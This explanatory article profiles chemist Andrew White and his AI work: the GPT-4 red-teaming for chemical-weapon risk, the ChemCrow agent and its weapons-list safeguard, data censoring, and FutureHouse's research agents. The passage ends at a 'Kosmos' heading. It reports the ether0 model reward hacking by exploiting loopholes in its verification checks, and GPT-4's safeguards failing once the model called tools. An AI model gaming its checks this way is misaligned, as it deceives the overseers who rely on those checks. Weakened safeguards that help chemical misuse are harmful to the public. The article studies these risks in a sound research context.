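# Andrew White on AI agents for science and the risk of chemical and biological misuse

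## From molecular simulation to testing GPT-4, up to early 2023

Andrew D. White is a chemical engineer who builds AI systems that carry out parts of scientific research. He was one of the first people to test whether such a system could help someone make a chemical weapon, and he has spoken publicly about that risk since 2023. Both lines of work use language models, which are programs that learn from a very large body of text to predict what comes next, and can therefore answer questions and write code. On its own, a language model only produces text. An agent is a language model that chooses actions, calls tools, reads the results and repeats until a task is done. Its tools are programs or services such as a literature search, a chemistry calculator or a robotic laboratory.

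Chemistry is a clear example of dual use, meaning research or technology that can serve both beneficial and harmful ends. Security specialists call the weapons of most concern CBRN, for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear. AI companies look for such dangers through red teaming, which means testing a system by deliberately trying to make it do harmful or unwanted things.

White earned his PhD at the University of Washington. According to his slides for *Automating Scientific Discovery at Scale* (2026), he became an assistant professor at the University of Rochester in 2015, received tenure in 2020, and co-founded the non-profit FutureHouse in 2023 and the company Edison Scientific in 2025. He told the podcast Latent Space in *Automating Science* (2026) that he resigned his tenured post in June 2025. He has a financial stake in the technology whose risks he assesses. Hocky and White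 (2026) disclose in *Looking back and to the future after four-plus years* that White owns shares in Edison Scientific and two other companies working to automate discovery.

### Fitting simulations to scarce measurements

White's first field was molecular dynamics, which uses a formula for the forces between atoms to compute how they move in a liquid or a protein. The formula is approximate, so the simulated averages often differ from laboratory measurements. As a postdoctoral researcher, White worked on using only a few measurements to correct a simulation. Infinitely many corrections can reproduce any one measurement, but the principle of maximum entropy selects the one that changes the simulation least.

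Let P(x) be the probability of an arrangement x of the atoms in the uncorrected simulation, and f(x) the value of the measured quantity in that arrangement. The corrected distribution P'(x) has to give the measured average of f while staying as close as possible to P. Closeness here means a small relative entropy, the sum of P'(x) ln[P'(x)/P(x)] over all arrangements. Minimising that sum under the constraint gives

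P'(x) ∝ P(x) exp(−λf(x)),

where λ is a single number, set so that the average of f matches the measurement. Amirkulova and White (2019), in *Recent Advances in Maximum Entropy Biasing Techniques for Molecular Dynamics*, state the same rule in terms of energy: the least disturbing correction adds a term directly proportional to the measured quantity.

A molecule might have two states, one with f = 1 and the other with f = 0. The simulation gives them equal probability, but the measured average of f is 0.7. The rule multiplies the first state's weight by exp(−λ), so its probability becomes exp(−λ)/(exp(−λ) + 1). Setting this to 0.7 gives exp(−λ) = 7/3, or λ of about −0.85. If the first state had several variants, their weights would all be multiplied by the same factor. Their relative probabilities would not change, because the measurement carries no information about them.

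A real liquid has too many arrangements to list, so White and Gregory Voth's method, experiment-directed simulation, searches for λ while the simulation runs. The program compares the running average with the target and adjusts λ, making smaller adjustments over time. Researchers then fix λ and run an ordinary simulation with the corrected energy. An independent review, *How to learn from inconsistencies* (2019), places the method among those that steer a simulation as it runs, rather than those that reweight the results afterwards.

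The method gave its best results on water. Amirkulova and White describe a quantum-mechanical simulation in which they corrected only the number of oxygen atoms around each oxygen atom. This brought the structure of the liquid close to X-ray measurements. It also greatly improved the diffusion rate, which they had not corrected, from about 0.005 to 0.06 square ångströms per picosecond, though this was still far below the experimental value of 0.23.

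White has since become critical of the field. In January 2026 he told Latent Space that molecular dynamics was "overrated", and that density functional theory, the quantum method used in the water work, was perhaps more so. He complained that specialists simulate water at 330 kelvin to imitate room temperature and choose approximations by how well they fit known results, yet still describe the outcome as derived from first principles. He added that such calculations leave out the impurities and irregular boundaries found in the catalysts that matter in industry.

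His main evidence is protein folding, the problem of predicting a protein's shape from its sequence. D. E. Shaw Research, which by his estimate had at least as much money as Google's DeepMind, built its own chips to run molecular dynamics very fast. White expected that group to solve the problem, on special machines that might fold one or two proteins a day. DeepMind's AlphaFold solved it instead by learning from a large archive of protein structures that experimenters had already determined, and it ran on a desktop computer. The comparison is fair in terms of resources, but White's own method was meant for cases where measurements are few, and AlphaFold's success is much weaker evidence about those cases.

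### From simulation to language models

White began to change direction in 2019, when he spent a sabbatical at a mathematics institute at the University of California, Los Angeles, during a programme on machine learning and physics. He then wrote a textbook, *Deep Learning for Molecules and Materials*, because the courses open to his students covered images and text but not the graphs and symmetries that chemists need. His group's software package exmol explains a model's prediction about a molecule by finding the smallest change to the molecule that flips the prediction. In later work on Bayesian optimization with in-context learning, a language model predicts the outcomes of new experiments from past ones described as text in its prompt, and a statistical rule uses the predictions and their uncertainty to choose which experiment to run next.

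He tried language models on chemistry early, with Glen Hocky, a chemist at New York University. Hocky and White (2021), in *Natural Language Processing Models That Automate Programming Will Transform Chemistry Research*, describe first trials of OpenAI's GPT-3 and of Codex, a version of GPT-3 tuned to write code. In one sentence, they asked Codex for the energy of a hydrogen molecule as its two atoms move apart. It produced working code and a plot they had not requested, and when they asked for the most accurate method, it switched to a far more demanding calculation. GPT-3 learned to pick chemical names out of a sentence from three worked examples, where earlier systems had needed thousands. It also wrote fluently about chemistry but failed simple questions about well-known chemical trends. Hocky and White chose these demonstrations by hand and did not score them. In August 2021, one journal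 editor doubted that many chemists would care.

White, Hocky and colleagues (2023) followed with a proper test in *Assessment of chemistry knowledge in large language models that generate code*. They wrote 84 problems across ten topics, from thermodynamics to spectroscopy. Each problem was a computer function with a short description of what it should do but no body, which the model had to write. In most cases, an automatic test then ran the code to check whether it worked. Nine of the co-authors graded by hand the answers that couldn't be tested automatically, such as plots.

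On the automatic tests, the publicly available models InCoder and CodeGen scored 17% and 35%, while OpenAI's Davinci scored 72% and its successor 75%. Davinci scored 57% on the problems that experts had to grade. The design worked in Davinci's favor, because the team had tested and adjusted the problems on it while writing them and the graders could see all the answers side by side. The wording around the problem accounted for about 30 percentage points of accuracy. Even a copyright notice at the top of the file could help, presumably because well-kept code tends to have one.

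In one answer, a simulation of a particle on a spring, every line was right except the one that moves the particle. The code drew each new position from scratch within a fixed range instead of letting the particle wander freely. The program ran, and for a very stiff spring its results would have looked correct. The models could not name any of 100 random molecules written as SMILES, the standard text code for chemical structures. Runcie, Deane and Imrie (2025), in *Assessing the Chemical Intelligence of Large Language Models*, put 816 questions on molecular structure to later models without tools. Those that reason at length before answering got 50% to 57% right and could now turn SMILES into names, while the others got 3% to 7%.

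White has mistakenly said in conversation that the test took place in 2019 or 2020. Codex did not exist until 2021, and the first report of the results came out in July 2022. OpenAI approached him the next month. People there were worried about CBRN risks and were looking for anyone who worked on both language models and chemistry. It was "a very short list of people", White said on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, in the episode *Automating Scientific Discovery, with Andrew White*, and it included him and Hocky. According to a disclosure in the published paper, White became a paid consultant to OpenAI after submitting it.

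### "The future of chemistry is language"

White set out the case for language models in a 2023 commentary for *Nature Reviews Chemistry*, "The future of chemistry is language". He predicted that they were "about to be stapled to every tool in chemistry" (quoted in the University of Rochester's *Large language models could be the catalyst for a new era*, 2023). He later told Latent Space that chemical knowledge is held in forms that do not fit together: papers, code, data on large populations, and models that predict a single property such as solubility. Because people have always coined words for whatever they needed to share, he argued, natural language is the one medium that already covers all of these forms, and a program that handles language well can join them.

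Chemists, however, think in graphs, shapes and distributions of electrons, and they draw on a whiteboard when words aren't enough. A system that works only in language may be limited by it, because language is an abstraction that people invented for other purposes. There is evidence for this concern. Georgia Tech reported that GPT-5, the best model on a test called MolLangBench, scored 86.2% at recognising features of molecules but only 43% at generating molecules.

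White replied that every other representation breaks down too. A drawing of bonds fails for some compounds, a single shape fails for flexible ones, and a full account of the electrons needs more computing power than anyone has. He also conceded that the thesis "may not be a correct opinion" and defended it as one that had let him move quickly. The objection mainly weakens the idea that language can stand in for chemical structure. It is a much weaker objection to the narrower claim that language can connect specialised programs, because then another program handles the structure. *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the paper that introduced White's agent ChemCrow, relies on that division of labour. GPT-4 could not reliably turn a chemical name into a structure, but an existing converter does it exactly.

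A 2023 paper that White co-wrote illustrated the narrower claim. It describes a hackathon where teams of chemists and materials scientists quickly built 14 prototypes around language models. Jablonka (2024), in *Transforming Chemistry With Transformers*, sorts the models' roles into three: directing other tools, extracting structured data from text, and storing practical knowledge that is hard to write as rules. Because these were prototypes, they are better evidence of how easily people could now connect such components than of how reliable the results were.

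When Hocky and White graded their 2021 forecasts in 2026, they counted agents among the developments they had failed to predict. They also marked as wrong their expectation that careful prompt-writing would become a vital skill. White came to agents largely through testing GPT-4.

### Testing GPT-4

White says he got access to GPT-4 in August 2022, while his university says it was September. OpenAI released the model publicly in March 2023. It had recruited about 50 academics and other experts for the red team. Murgia (2023) reported in the *Financial Times* article *OpenAI's red team* that they each spent 10 to 40 hours testing the model over several months, and that most of those interviewed were paid about $100 an hour. White recalls that "nobody knew what they were doing", since there was no earlier exercise to copy.

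He gave his first public account in that article in April 2023. He had used GPT-4 to suggest a new compound that could act as a chemical weapon, and had connected it to outside sources of information that let it take the task further. He expected the technology to make chemistry faster and more accurate for everyone, but he also saw a "significant risk of people doing dangerous chemistry. Right now, that exists."

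In late 2024, White gave The Cognitive Revolution a longer account, in which his view shifts more. For about a month he was alarmed because the model answered questions about dangerous syntheses in coherent, confident steps. Then he drew out the structures, followed the atoms from one step to the next, and found that the syntheses were made up. The model had no working understanding of how atoms pass between molecules. For the next two months or so, he thought there was "nothing to this" beyond a good incremental improvement.

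When he connected the model to tools in late November and December, he became alarmed again. He used ReAct, a published method in which the model alternates between writing out its reasoning and calling an outside program. He was surprised that the safeguards OpenAI was building had no effect once the model was calling tools, and that the model made real progress when it had to use the tools for the chemistry and could not edit molecules itself.

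The two accounts are more consistent than they first appear. The result in the *Financial Times* depended on added sources of information, so it belongs with the second alarm. The newspaper left out the stage between the two alarms, when White checked the model's unaided chemistry and found it worthless, which matters for interpreting the warning. Suggesting a compound is also far from making one, and neither account includes a laboratory test of anything the model proposed. The later account relies on White's memory of his changes of mind two years afterwards, and he was unsure which software had been available when.

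OpenAI described a similar case in the GPT-4 system card, the safety document released with the model. A red teamer gave the model a literature search and several other chemistry tools, then had it work through a chain of tasks that started from one compound and led to related ones. OpenAI does not name White in the passage, but the set-up closely resembles his. The example supports his main technical point, that testing the model alone will miss what it can do as part of a larger system.

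OpenAI's testers concluded that GPT-4's main contribution was to gather public but hard-to-find information and explain it in terms a non-expert could follow, which shortened the research. The company also acknowledged that making a weapon takes more than information. Nobody had rigorously compared the model with an ordinary search engine, so the testing did not measure uplift, the extra ability a person gains from an AI system over what they could do with other available sources.

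Lauren Kahn, a fellow tester from the Council on Foreign Relations, considered roughly that question and came away calmer. "I didn't think it was that scary," she said, as Gaulkin (2023) reported in *What happened when WMD experts tried to make the GPT-4 AI do* for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. She saw GPT-4 as one more tool for malicious people who exist anyway, although she found its detailed, procedural answers "a little bit novel". Her view is significant because she worked mostly with a version that lacked the safety training, but it does not directly contradict White's. Kahn spent about ten hours on disinformation, hacking and the disruption of military systems, and did not test chemical synthesis. She judged the model by itself and said the question would need another look if someone connected it to other systems, which White had already done.

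## ChemCrow and the alarm over chemical misuse, 2023

White turned his experiments with tools into ChemCrow, an agent that uses GPT-4 for reasoning and 18 specialised tools for chemistry. He built it with Philippe Schwaller's group at EPFL, a technical university in Lausanne, and with IBM Research. The team described it in *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, which appeared as a preprint in April 2023 and in a journal in May 2024.

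### How ChemCrow works

ChemCrow uses ReAct, the method White had tried while testing GPT-4. The program first gives GPT-4 a list of the tools and explains what each one does and what input it needs. GPT-4 then has to respond in a fixed format. It describes where the task stands and what should come next under the label "Thought", names a tool under "Action", and writes the tool's input under "Action Input". The program pauses the model, runs the tool and adds the result to the text under "Observation". GPT-4 then writes another Thought, and the loop repeats until it writes a final answer.

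Some of ChemCrow's tools are general, such as web search, White's literature-search program PaperQA, and a tool for asking the user questions. Others look up a molecule's structure, price or patent status, or predict what a reaction will produce. One tool operates RoboRXN, IBM's robotic laboratory, over the internet.

In the team's main example, a user asked ChemCrow to plan and carry out the synthesis of an insect repellent. ChemCrow used its tools to choose DEET, a common repellent. IBM's planning software then worked out a synthesis route and translated it into machine-readable steps. Such steps often fail the platform's checks, for instance because they use too little solvent or include an invalid purification step. A chemist would normally correct these errors by hand, but ChemCrow feeds the error messages back to GPT-4, which edits and resubmits the procedure until the platform accepts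 it. ChemCrow then asks the user for permission to start the robot.

### Results and grading

The robot made DEET and three known catalysts. According to the preprint of *Augmenting large language models with chemistry tools*, the team identified the products by mass spectrometry, and the measured masses matched the calculated ones. This is good evidence that the robot made the right compounds, but it doesn't show the yield. The team acknowledged that someone with the same tools could probably have got the same result by using them one at a time.

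In another example, the user asked for a new dye molecule that absorbs light most strongly at a wavelength of 369 nanometres. ChemCrow cleaned a dataset, trained a statistical model on it and proposed a candidate. Chemists made the molecule and measured its absorption peak at 336 nanometres. The compound was new and its peak was roughly right, but one molecule is too few to show how often the method would work.

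The wider evaluation compared ChemCrow on 14 tasks with plain GPT-4, which had no tools or internet access. For the first preprint, the authors graded the answers themselves and recommended that impartial chemists repeat the grading. Four expert chemists later did so. The team shuffled the order of the answers and added a step that rewrote ChemCrow's output in the style of an ordinary assistant, which made it harder for the graders to tell the two systems apart.

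The chemists strongly preferred ChemCrow, especially on the harder tasks. Plain GPT-4 did better only on easy ones, such as making DEET or paracetamol, where it could rely on what it had memorised. But when the team had GPT-4 grade the answers in the role of a teacher, it gave plain GPT-4 higher marks. Asked for a synthesis of a known catalyst, ChemCrow proposed a single step that the chemists rated highly, while plain GPT-4 proposed a long series of steps that did not lead to the catalyst. The GPT-4 grader still scored plain GPT-4's answer higher and praised its "deep understanding of organic synthesis".

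A model that cannot solve a problem is also likely to struggle to spot a wrong solution, so its grades tend to reward fluency. Because experts are slow and expensive, evaluators of other systems may also be tempted to let one model grade another. In ChemCrow's evaluation, relying on a model's grades would have reversed the result. In a safety test, it could lead evaluators to mistake a made-up synthesis for evidence of a dangerous ability, as White had done in his first month with GPT-4.

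GPT-4 still made errors when it had tools. The team ran one question about two catalysts five times, and the prediction tool returned the correct products every time. In two runs, GPT-4 misread the text code for one product and explained the wrong reaction. General models have since partly overcome this weakness, as the 2025 tests of reasoning models showed. White told Latent Space in January 2026 that his group no longer had to "hold their hands so much".

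### The safeguard and the changing account of risk

In the first preprint, White and his co-authors wrote that people could turn ChemCrow to malicious ends "with relative ease", and repeated his finding that tools undermine a model's safeguards. They described a scenario in which ChemCrow looks for new compounds related to a known nerve agent and drafts an enquiry to a company that makes chemicals to order. The company might not refuse, since nobody would have tested the compounds for toxicity.

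They also gave an example with a much milder substance, THC, the main psychoactive compound in cannabis. When asked about the hazards of making it, plain GPT-4 declined to discuss the synthesis and offered general safety advice, while ChemCrow looked up a reaction and reported on the chemicals involved. The GPT-4 grader gave ChemCrow 9 out of 10 and the refusal, which was the safer answer, 5.

The team then built in a safeguard. Whenever a user asks for a synthesis, ChemCrow compares the molecule with the schedules of the Chemical Weapons Convention and with the export-control list of the Australia Group, an association of governments that coordinates such controls. If the molecule is on a list, ChemCrow stops. If it isn't, ChemCrow scores how closely its structure resembles the listed ones, from 0 to 1, and issues a warning if the score is above 0.35. ChemCrow also runs a separate check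 for explosives. When the team asked for a molecule similar to nitroglycerin, ChemCrow found that the compound was explosive and stopped before planning a synthesis.

A list can only contain compounds that somebody has already recognised as dangerous. The similarity score extends it a little, but it compares structures, and two molecules with quite different structures can have the same effect on the body. A high score also leads only to a warning, whereas an exact match ends the task. The check is part of ChemCrow's own code, so it doesn't restrict anyone who connects similar tools without it.

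Later versions of the ChemCrow paper scaled back the warning about misuse as the safeguard was added. A revised preprint dropped the nerve-agent scenario and described the new protections as resistant to clever prompting, but its abstract still referred to "a significant risk of misuse". The journal version has no section on deliberate misuse. It discusses accidents, faulty reasoning and intellectual property, and concludes that extensive safeguards are "not currently essential" because ChemCrow poses risks similar to those of the separate open-source tools.

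Comparing ChemCrow with what people could already use is the right way to judge uplift, but the journal version's conclusion is hard to reconcile with its other claims. White and his co-authors say ChemCrow lowers barriers for non-experts. If it does, it could give them abilities that the separate tools would not, even if experts gain little. The team did not test whether non-experts could do more with ChemCrow than without it, so neither the early alarm nor the later reassurance was based on a measurement.

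White's later survey of the field, *A review of large language models and autonomous agents in chemistry*, returns to the subject of deliberate misuse. It acknowledges that people could use ChemCrow for malicious purposes, cites the safety checks as the response, and recommends careful use. It also reports accuracy scores of 9.24 out of 10 for ChemCrow and 4.79 for GPT-4. This gap is close to the 4.4-point gap in the first preprint, so the scores may come from the authors' own grading rather than from the later panel of chemists.

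### Censoring the data

In the same month as the first preprint, White proposed a different kind of protection, aimed at the new compounds that a list would miss. Campbell, Herington and White (2023) wrote *Censoring Chemical Data to Mitigate Dual Use Risk* in response to an experiment by Fabio Urbina and colleagues, who worked on software for drug discovery. Urbina's group had changed its program to reward toxicity instead of penalising it. In under six hours, the program generated 40,000 molecules, including known nerve agents and new compounds that it predicted to be more toxic than VX, one of the best-known nerve agents. For safety reasons, nobody made the new compounds to test the predictions.

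Campbell and her co-authors describe the path from intent to harm as a chain. A person has to choose a method, then design, manufacture, test and deploy the weapon, and each step is a barrier that takes expertise or resources to overcome. The overall chance of success is the product of the chances at each step. Suppose, for illustration, that a group has a one in ten chance of managing the design and a one in ten chance of managing the manufacture. Its chance of managing both is 1%. Software that made the design certain would raise that to 10%, but nine attempts in ten would still fail at manufacture.

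The chances also depend on who is trying. Low-resource actors are ordinary people who can buy only what consumer shops sell. Moderate-resource actors are committed and fairly knowledgeable individuals or small groups with some access to laboratory equipment or specialist suppliers. The paper's example is Aum Shinrikyo, the cult that released sarin in the Tokyo subway in 1995. High-resource actors are states, or organisations that can recruit experts and work for years. The proposal is meant to hinder the first two groups.

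Developers can intervene at three levels. The first is inference, when someone uses a finished model, and here developers can refuse requests or filter answers, as ChemCrow's safeguard does. Campbell and colleagues considered such filters weak against anyone with elementary knowledge of machine learning, because users can rephrase their requests, and can switch the filter off if they run the model on their own computer. They cited the ChemCrow preprint among their evidence that GPT-4 could help with dangerous syntheses. The second level is the model, which developers can make perform badly on sensitive subjects or make hard to retrain. This does not stop someone from building a new model, and useful chemistry models are small enough to train on consumer hardware. The third level is the data from which people build models.

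The simplest safeguard is to leave dangerous molecules out of the dataset. A model trained on the rest might still extrapolate to them, so the paper proposes keeping them and adding random errors only to their entries. Researchers could then share the dataset openly and use it for harmless molecules.

Let x be a description of a molecule, y its measured property and f̂(x) a trained model's prediction of y. Let s = 1 when the property falls in the sensitive range, for example above a chosen level of toxicity, and s = 0 otherwise. The aim is a much larger average squared error in the sensitive region than in the safe one:

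E[(f̂(x) − y)² | s = 1] ≫ E[(f̂(x) − y)² | s = 0].

Two different things can make the error large, as a standard decomposition shows. For one molecule, averaged over many models trained on different noisy samples,

E[(f̂(x) − y)²] = (E[f̂(x)] − y)² + Var[f̂(x)].

The first term is the squared bias, the amount by which the models are wrong on average. The second is the variance, the amount by which they disagree with one another. Random errors in y with an average of zero add variance but no bias. They are a weak defence on their own, because someone with enough data can average them away.

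Errors in x do more damage. They obscure the relationship between molecule and property, so the model learns one that is too flat and underestimates extreme values. For a straight line, the fitted slope is multiplied by Var(x)/(Var(x) + Var(δ)), where δ is the added error. If the errors vary as much as x itself, the slope halves, and collecting more data of the same kind does not restore it.

This reasoning assumes that a model learns the sensitive and safe regions separately, which may not hold for a neural network because its internal settings are shared across all the data. The team therefore ran three tests:

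- **A cubic curve.** They fitted curves to random samples of 25 points from y = x³ − x² with a little background noise. Errors in y increased the variance without adding bias, and errors in x increased both, as the theory predicts. Leaving out the sensitive points also produced a large difference in error, but made the fits less stable in the safe region too.
- **A neural network on artificial data.** With 50 input variables, errors in x led to worse predictions in the sensitive region than leaving the data out did.
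- **A neural network on real molecules.** The property was lipophilicity, a molecule's preference for an oily solvent over water. The team could not add a random number to a molecule's structure, so they replaced each sensitive molecule with a more or less similar one. This worked about as well as leaving the molecules out, while errors in y had little effect in most cases.

So simply leaving out the sensitive data, which the method was meant to improve on, was often enough. The remaining advantage of selective noise is that a publisher can choose how strong the errors are. The evidence for the method is also indirect. The team used lipophilicity as a stand-in for a dangerous property, ran no tests on toxicity data, and left the method's robustness to future work. Chemists also use toxicity predictions to avoid harming people by accident, and Campbell and her co-authors accept that any loss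 of accuracy has to be weighed against that use.

This approach does little to stop states, which can measure the properties again and rebuild the datasets and models themselves. It also does nothing about known weapons, whose effects do not need predicting. For those weapons, the later steps in the chain are the barriers that matter.

### The reaction in Washington

White's warning about "dangerous chemistry" spread quickly that April, through coverage such as Business Insider's *A professor hired by OpenAI to test GPT-4 says there's 'significant risk'* (2023). He told Latent Space in 2026 that the ChemCrow paper set off a "crazy storm" among people anxious about the speed of AI progress, and that he ended up visiting the White House. By his account, the national security adviser presented the paper to the president around the time of a summit with technology company heads. White believed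 it was the only time a scientific paper had received its own slot on the president's schedule. He was unsure of the adviser's name, but according to the podcast's show notes, it was Jake Sullivan, and the slot was 30 minutes long.

Other sources support part of White's account. The White House (2023) reported a meeting on AI with company heads on 4 May 2023, a few weeks after the preprint, and listed Sullivan and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, among the participants. In a 2024 alumni profile, Rose-Hulman, White's former college, reported that he met representatives of the White House and the National Security Council, but linked those meetings to his testing of GPT-4. The summit is therefore documented and the visit is plausible, but the claim about the presentation to the president rests on White's word.

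White also recalls meeting several security agencies. One asked what the work meant for explosives. Another asked about nuclear "breakout time", which is how long a country would need to produce enough material for a bomb. ChemCrow's tests did not involve nuclear material, and White remembers answering that he was "not really sure".

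## Building and testing automated scientists, 2023 to 2026

After ChemCrow, White took a sabbatical from Rochester and co-founded FutureHouse, a non-profit laboratory in San Francisco that aimed to automate scientific discovery. His co-founder, Sam Rodriques, wanted a way to do science outside both universities and large technology companies, and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, backed the project. In *Announcing Edison Scientific*, which introduced a commercial offshoot in November 2025, Rodriques and White (2025) recalled that they had expected to need ten years to build agents that could do even semi-autonomous research.

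White strictly defines an AI Scientist as a system that takes a general direction of discovery and returns experimental results, analysis and a paper on a new finding that could pass peer review in its field. FutureHouse's *What is an AI Scientist?* points out that a chatbot with a literature search would qualify under looser definitions. In FutureHouse's scheme, a human chooses a quest, such as working out how the brain functions. The AI Scientist pursues it by forming and testing hypotheses, and gives specific tasks to simpler agents. The ambition is older than language models. In a Bluesky post, White (2025) traced the term to 2008 and gave the example of Adam, a robot that studied yeast.

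### Reading the literature

FutureHouse began with the simpler agents. PaperQA, which ChemCrow already used, answers questions from scientific papers. Its 2024 successor, PaperQA2, turns a question into search keywords and searches the full text of papers. A language model then summarises how each passage relates to the question and filters out the irrelevant ones. The agent writes its answer from what remains and cites a page for every sentence.

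In the title of their paper, White and his colleagues described the results as "superhuman", based on a comparison with PhD biologists on questions about the literature. One question in White's slides asks what percentage of fruit flies with a certain mutation finish developing, with six figures to choose from. Answering it means finding one number in a specialised paper. That is part of research, but it is a narrower skill than the "synthesis of scientific knowledge" in the title, and a program that can read very many papers has an advantage at it.

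The team also used PaperQA2 to find contradictions between papers. A version named WikiCrow wrote Wikipedia-style articles with citations, which the team judged better than the human-written ones on Wikipedia. Expert review articles would have been a harder standard, because volunteers write Wikipedia and its coverage of specialised subjects is uneven.

### Benchmarks and their limits

The fruit-fly question comes from LAB-Bench, a set of tests that FutureHouse released in 2024. It covers practical research tasks such as searching the literature and planning laboratory protocols, whereas earlier tests mostly covered textbook knowledge. *LLMs outperform experts on challenging biology benchmarks* (2025) reports that the best models beat the expert score on LAB-Bench's DNA-cloning problems without tools. Laurent (2026) introduced a successor, *LABBench2*, which has 15 parts and covers similar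 tasks.

BixBench, from March 2025, tests how well AI models analyze data. FutureHouse and a partner company, ScienceMachine, took about 300 hypotheses from about 50 published papers, together with the data needed to accept or reject them. White wrote at the launch that people needed 4.2 hours to solve the problems and that leading models got 10% to 20% right. In January 2026 he told Latent Space that models were reaching 60% to 70%, and that human analysts agree with one another only about 70% of the time.

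This makes high scores hard to interpret. LLM Stats' *BixBench* page lists a score of 80.5% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If two competent analysts agree on 70% of the problems, a score above that may partly reflect a model making the same choices as whoever wrote the answer key. Anthropic's *Evaluating Claude For Bioinformatics With BioMysteryBench* shows how much these choices can vary. To find out why a diabetes drug fails in some patients, one researcher might compare their genomes and another their gut bacteria. White's remedy is to run an agent a hundred times and check whether it reaches the same conclusion when it makes different choices in the analysis.

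Edison Scientific, the commercial offshoot, moved to much longer tasks in August 2026. Koch (2026), introducing *BixBench3*, noted that most existing tests use analyses that a person could finish in about an hour. Each of the 20 new tasks gives an agent the raw data of a published study, an objective and a general plan. A program compares the agent's output files, 138 in all, with those of the original study. Providing the plan should reduce the problem of legitimate disagreement but can't remove it. Edison Scientific (2026) tested 13 models. Their average scores ranged from 0.00 to 0.48 out of 1, and GPT 5.6 Sol scored highest. An average attempt took 6.8 hours and cost $43.

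FutureHouse also checked a test written by others, Humanity's Last Exam, whose very difficult questions AI companies use to compare their leading models. FutureHouse analysed the chemistry and biology questions itself and had outside PhD holders evaluate them. In July 2025 White reported that about 30% of these questions were probably invalid. If the answer key were wrong for 30% of the questions, a model that answered everything correctly would score only 70%, and a model could score higher only by reproducing some of the errors. Edison later announced a curated "gold" subset of the exam.

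### Training ether0

FutureHouse also trained its own models. Its software framework Aviary (2024) separates the agent, which makes decisions and improves with training, from the environment, which contains the tools and the state of the task and is not trained. This lets developers train one agent on many kinds of scientific work and improve a whole system even when part of it is a commercial model whose inner workings they cannot see.

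The most detailed example of training is ether0, a chemistry model with 24 billion parameters, the numbers that a model learns. In early 2025, general models could discuss chemistry fluently but miscounted the oxygen atoms in a molecule. In *Training a Scientific Reasoning Model for Chemistry*, Narayanan, Braza and colleagues (2025) report that they started from Mistral-Small-24B, an openly available model, and trained it on 577,790 tasks involving molecules that chemists had made. They used verifiable rewards, which are training signals computed by automatically checking the answer. The tasks include proposing a molecule with a given formula, making a molecule more soluble and predicting the product of a reaction.

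For each problem, the model writes a group of answers. An answer earns a reward r of 1 if it has the right format and passes the check, and otherwise 0. The training program then computes how much better each answer did than the rest of its group:

A = (r − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

If one answer in four is correct, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so A is about 1.7 for the correct answer and −0.6 for each of the others. Training makes the reasoning behind the correct answer more likely and the reasoning behind the others less likely. If all four answers are right, or all four wrong, the model learns almost nothing from the problem. According to the preprint by Narayanan and colleagues, such problems could make up 90% of a batch, so the team kept a store of problems that had recently produced mixed results and drew on it often.

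They first trained seven specialist versions on different groups of tasks. They then taught a single model to imitate the specialists' correct answers, and finished with another round of rewards across all tasks. One task began with no worked examples and stayed at 0% accuracy for the first 100 training steps, until the model happened to get a few answers right and began to improve. The model also invented words, including "reductamol", which appeared around step 50 and became a regular part of its reasoning.

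In the preprint's tests, ether0 beat general models, other chemistry models and four human contractors on every task with an open answer. The contractors could use a drawing program but could not look anything up. On multiple-choice questions ether0 got 50.1%, slightly below the 52.2% of OpenAI's o1. Its best result was in learning from little data. After 46,000 examples it predicted the products of reactions with 70% accuracy, while the Molecular Transformer, a specialised program trained on nearly 480,000 reactions, reached 64.1%. The training also left ether0 unable to hold a conversation. The team added in the release announcement, *ether0* (2025), that it does poorly on standard chemistry tests.

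### How the model exploited its rewards

This kind of training reinforces any answer that passes the check, including answers nobody wanted. This is called reward hacking, and White describes it step by step in an interview with Latent Space.

In one task, the model had to propose a single-step reaction that would make a target molecule. At first it removed one atom from the target and listed the rest as an ingredient to buy, though nobody sells it. The team then required at least one ingredient to be commercially available, and the model began adding nitrogen, which is available but took no part in the reaction. When the team required the available ingredient to take part, the model proposed acid-base reactions, in which a common acid only transfers a single atom.

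Each of these rules left at least one ingredient unchecked, so the model could propose one that was as hard to make as the product itself. The team therefore required every ingredient to be purchasable. White had hesitated to do this because chemists sometimes order custom compounds, so the rule rejects some good answers. The team also had to compile a catalogue of what suppliers sell and search it fast enough to keep up with training. They stored the catalogue in a Bloom filter, a compact data structure that checks membership quickly but occasionally accepts an item that isn't on the list.

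In another task, the model had to propose a molecule with a specified number of atoms of each element. It met the counts by stringing nitrogen atoms together, which tends to produce explosive or impossible compounds. White kept telling his colleagues that chains of six nitrogens could not exist, until one of them sent him a new paper in *Nature* reporting the synthesis of such a compound under extreme conditions. He still regarded the model's nitrogen chains as reward hacking. The team added a check that breaks each proposed molecule into rings and small groups to assess whether chemists could plausibly make it.

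Even the final checks are imperfect substitutes for a laboratory. In the synthesis task, ether0 receives a reward if the Molecular Transformer predicts that the proposed ingredients would produce the target. Nobody ran the reactions, so the reward shows only that the two models agree. ether0 had also outperformed the Molecular Transformer at predicting reactions.

### Robin and the eye-disease experiment

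In early 2025, FutureHouse released MDCrow, an agent that sets up and analyses molecular dynamics simulations, White's former field. In May, it released the FutureHouse Platform, which gave outside scientists free access to four research agents.

Robin followed later that month and joined the existing agents into a loop. It proposes many hypotheses, discards those already tested or contradicted in the literature, and suggests experiments suited to what the laboratory has in stock. People run the experiments, an agent analyses the data, and Robin proposes the next round. White describes the approach as trying more ideas, faster, rather than having better ones. Google's AI co-scientist also generates many hypotheses, but it uses language models to rank them, whereas Robin filters them against papers and data.

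The team applied Robin to dry age-related macular degeneration, a common cause of blindness in which debris builds up in the eye. About four weeks of experiments led to ripasudil, an existing drug. White had also asked eye specialists which hypotheses looked best. They agreed on the top ten, but beyond that their rankings were nearly random, and their favourite was not the one that succeeded. This persuaded him to trust experiments and data over expert votes. However, a small set of experiments on one disease can't show how often experts pick badly.

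White has called ripasudil "a very good medicine" for the disease. His description at the time, "a potential new treatment", fits the evidence better, because four weeks in a laboratory can't show whether a drug preserves sight. Critics also disputed that the idea was new, and pointed to a master's thesis from about 2012 that they said proposed the same mechanism on page 38. White suspects that its author made a typing error and meant the wet form of the disease, but he conceded that there may be one earlier report. If the thesis does propose the mechanism, Robin's literature check missed it, but the experimental result would still stand.

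### Kosmos

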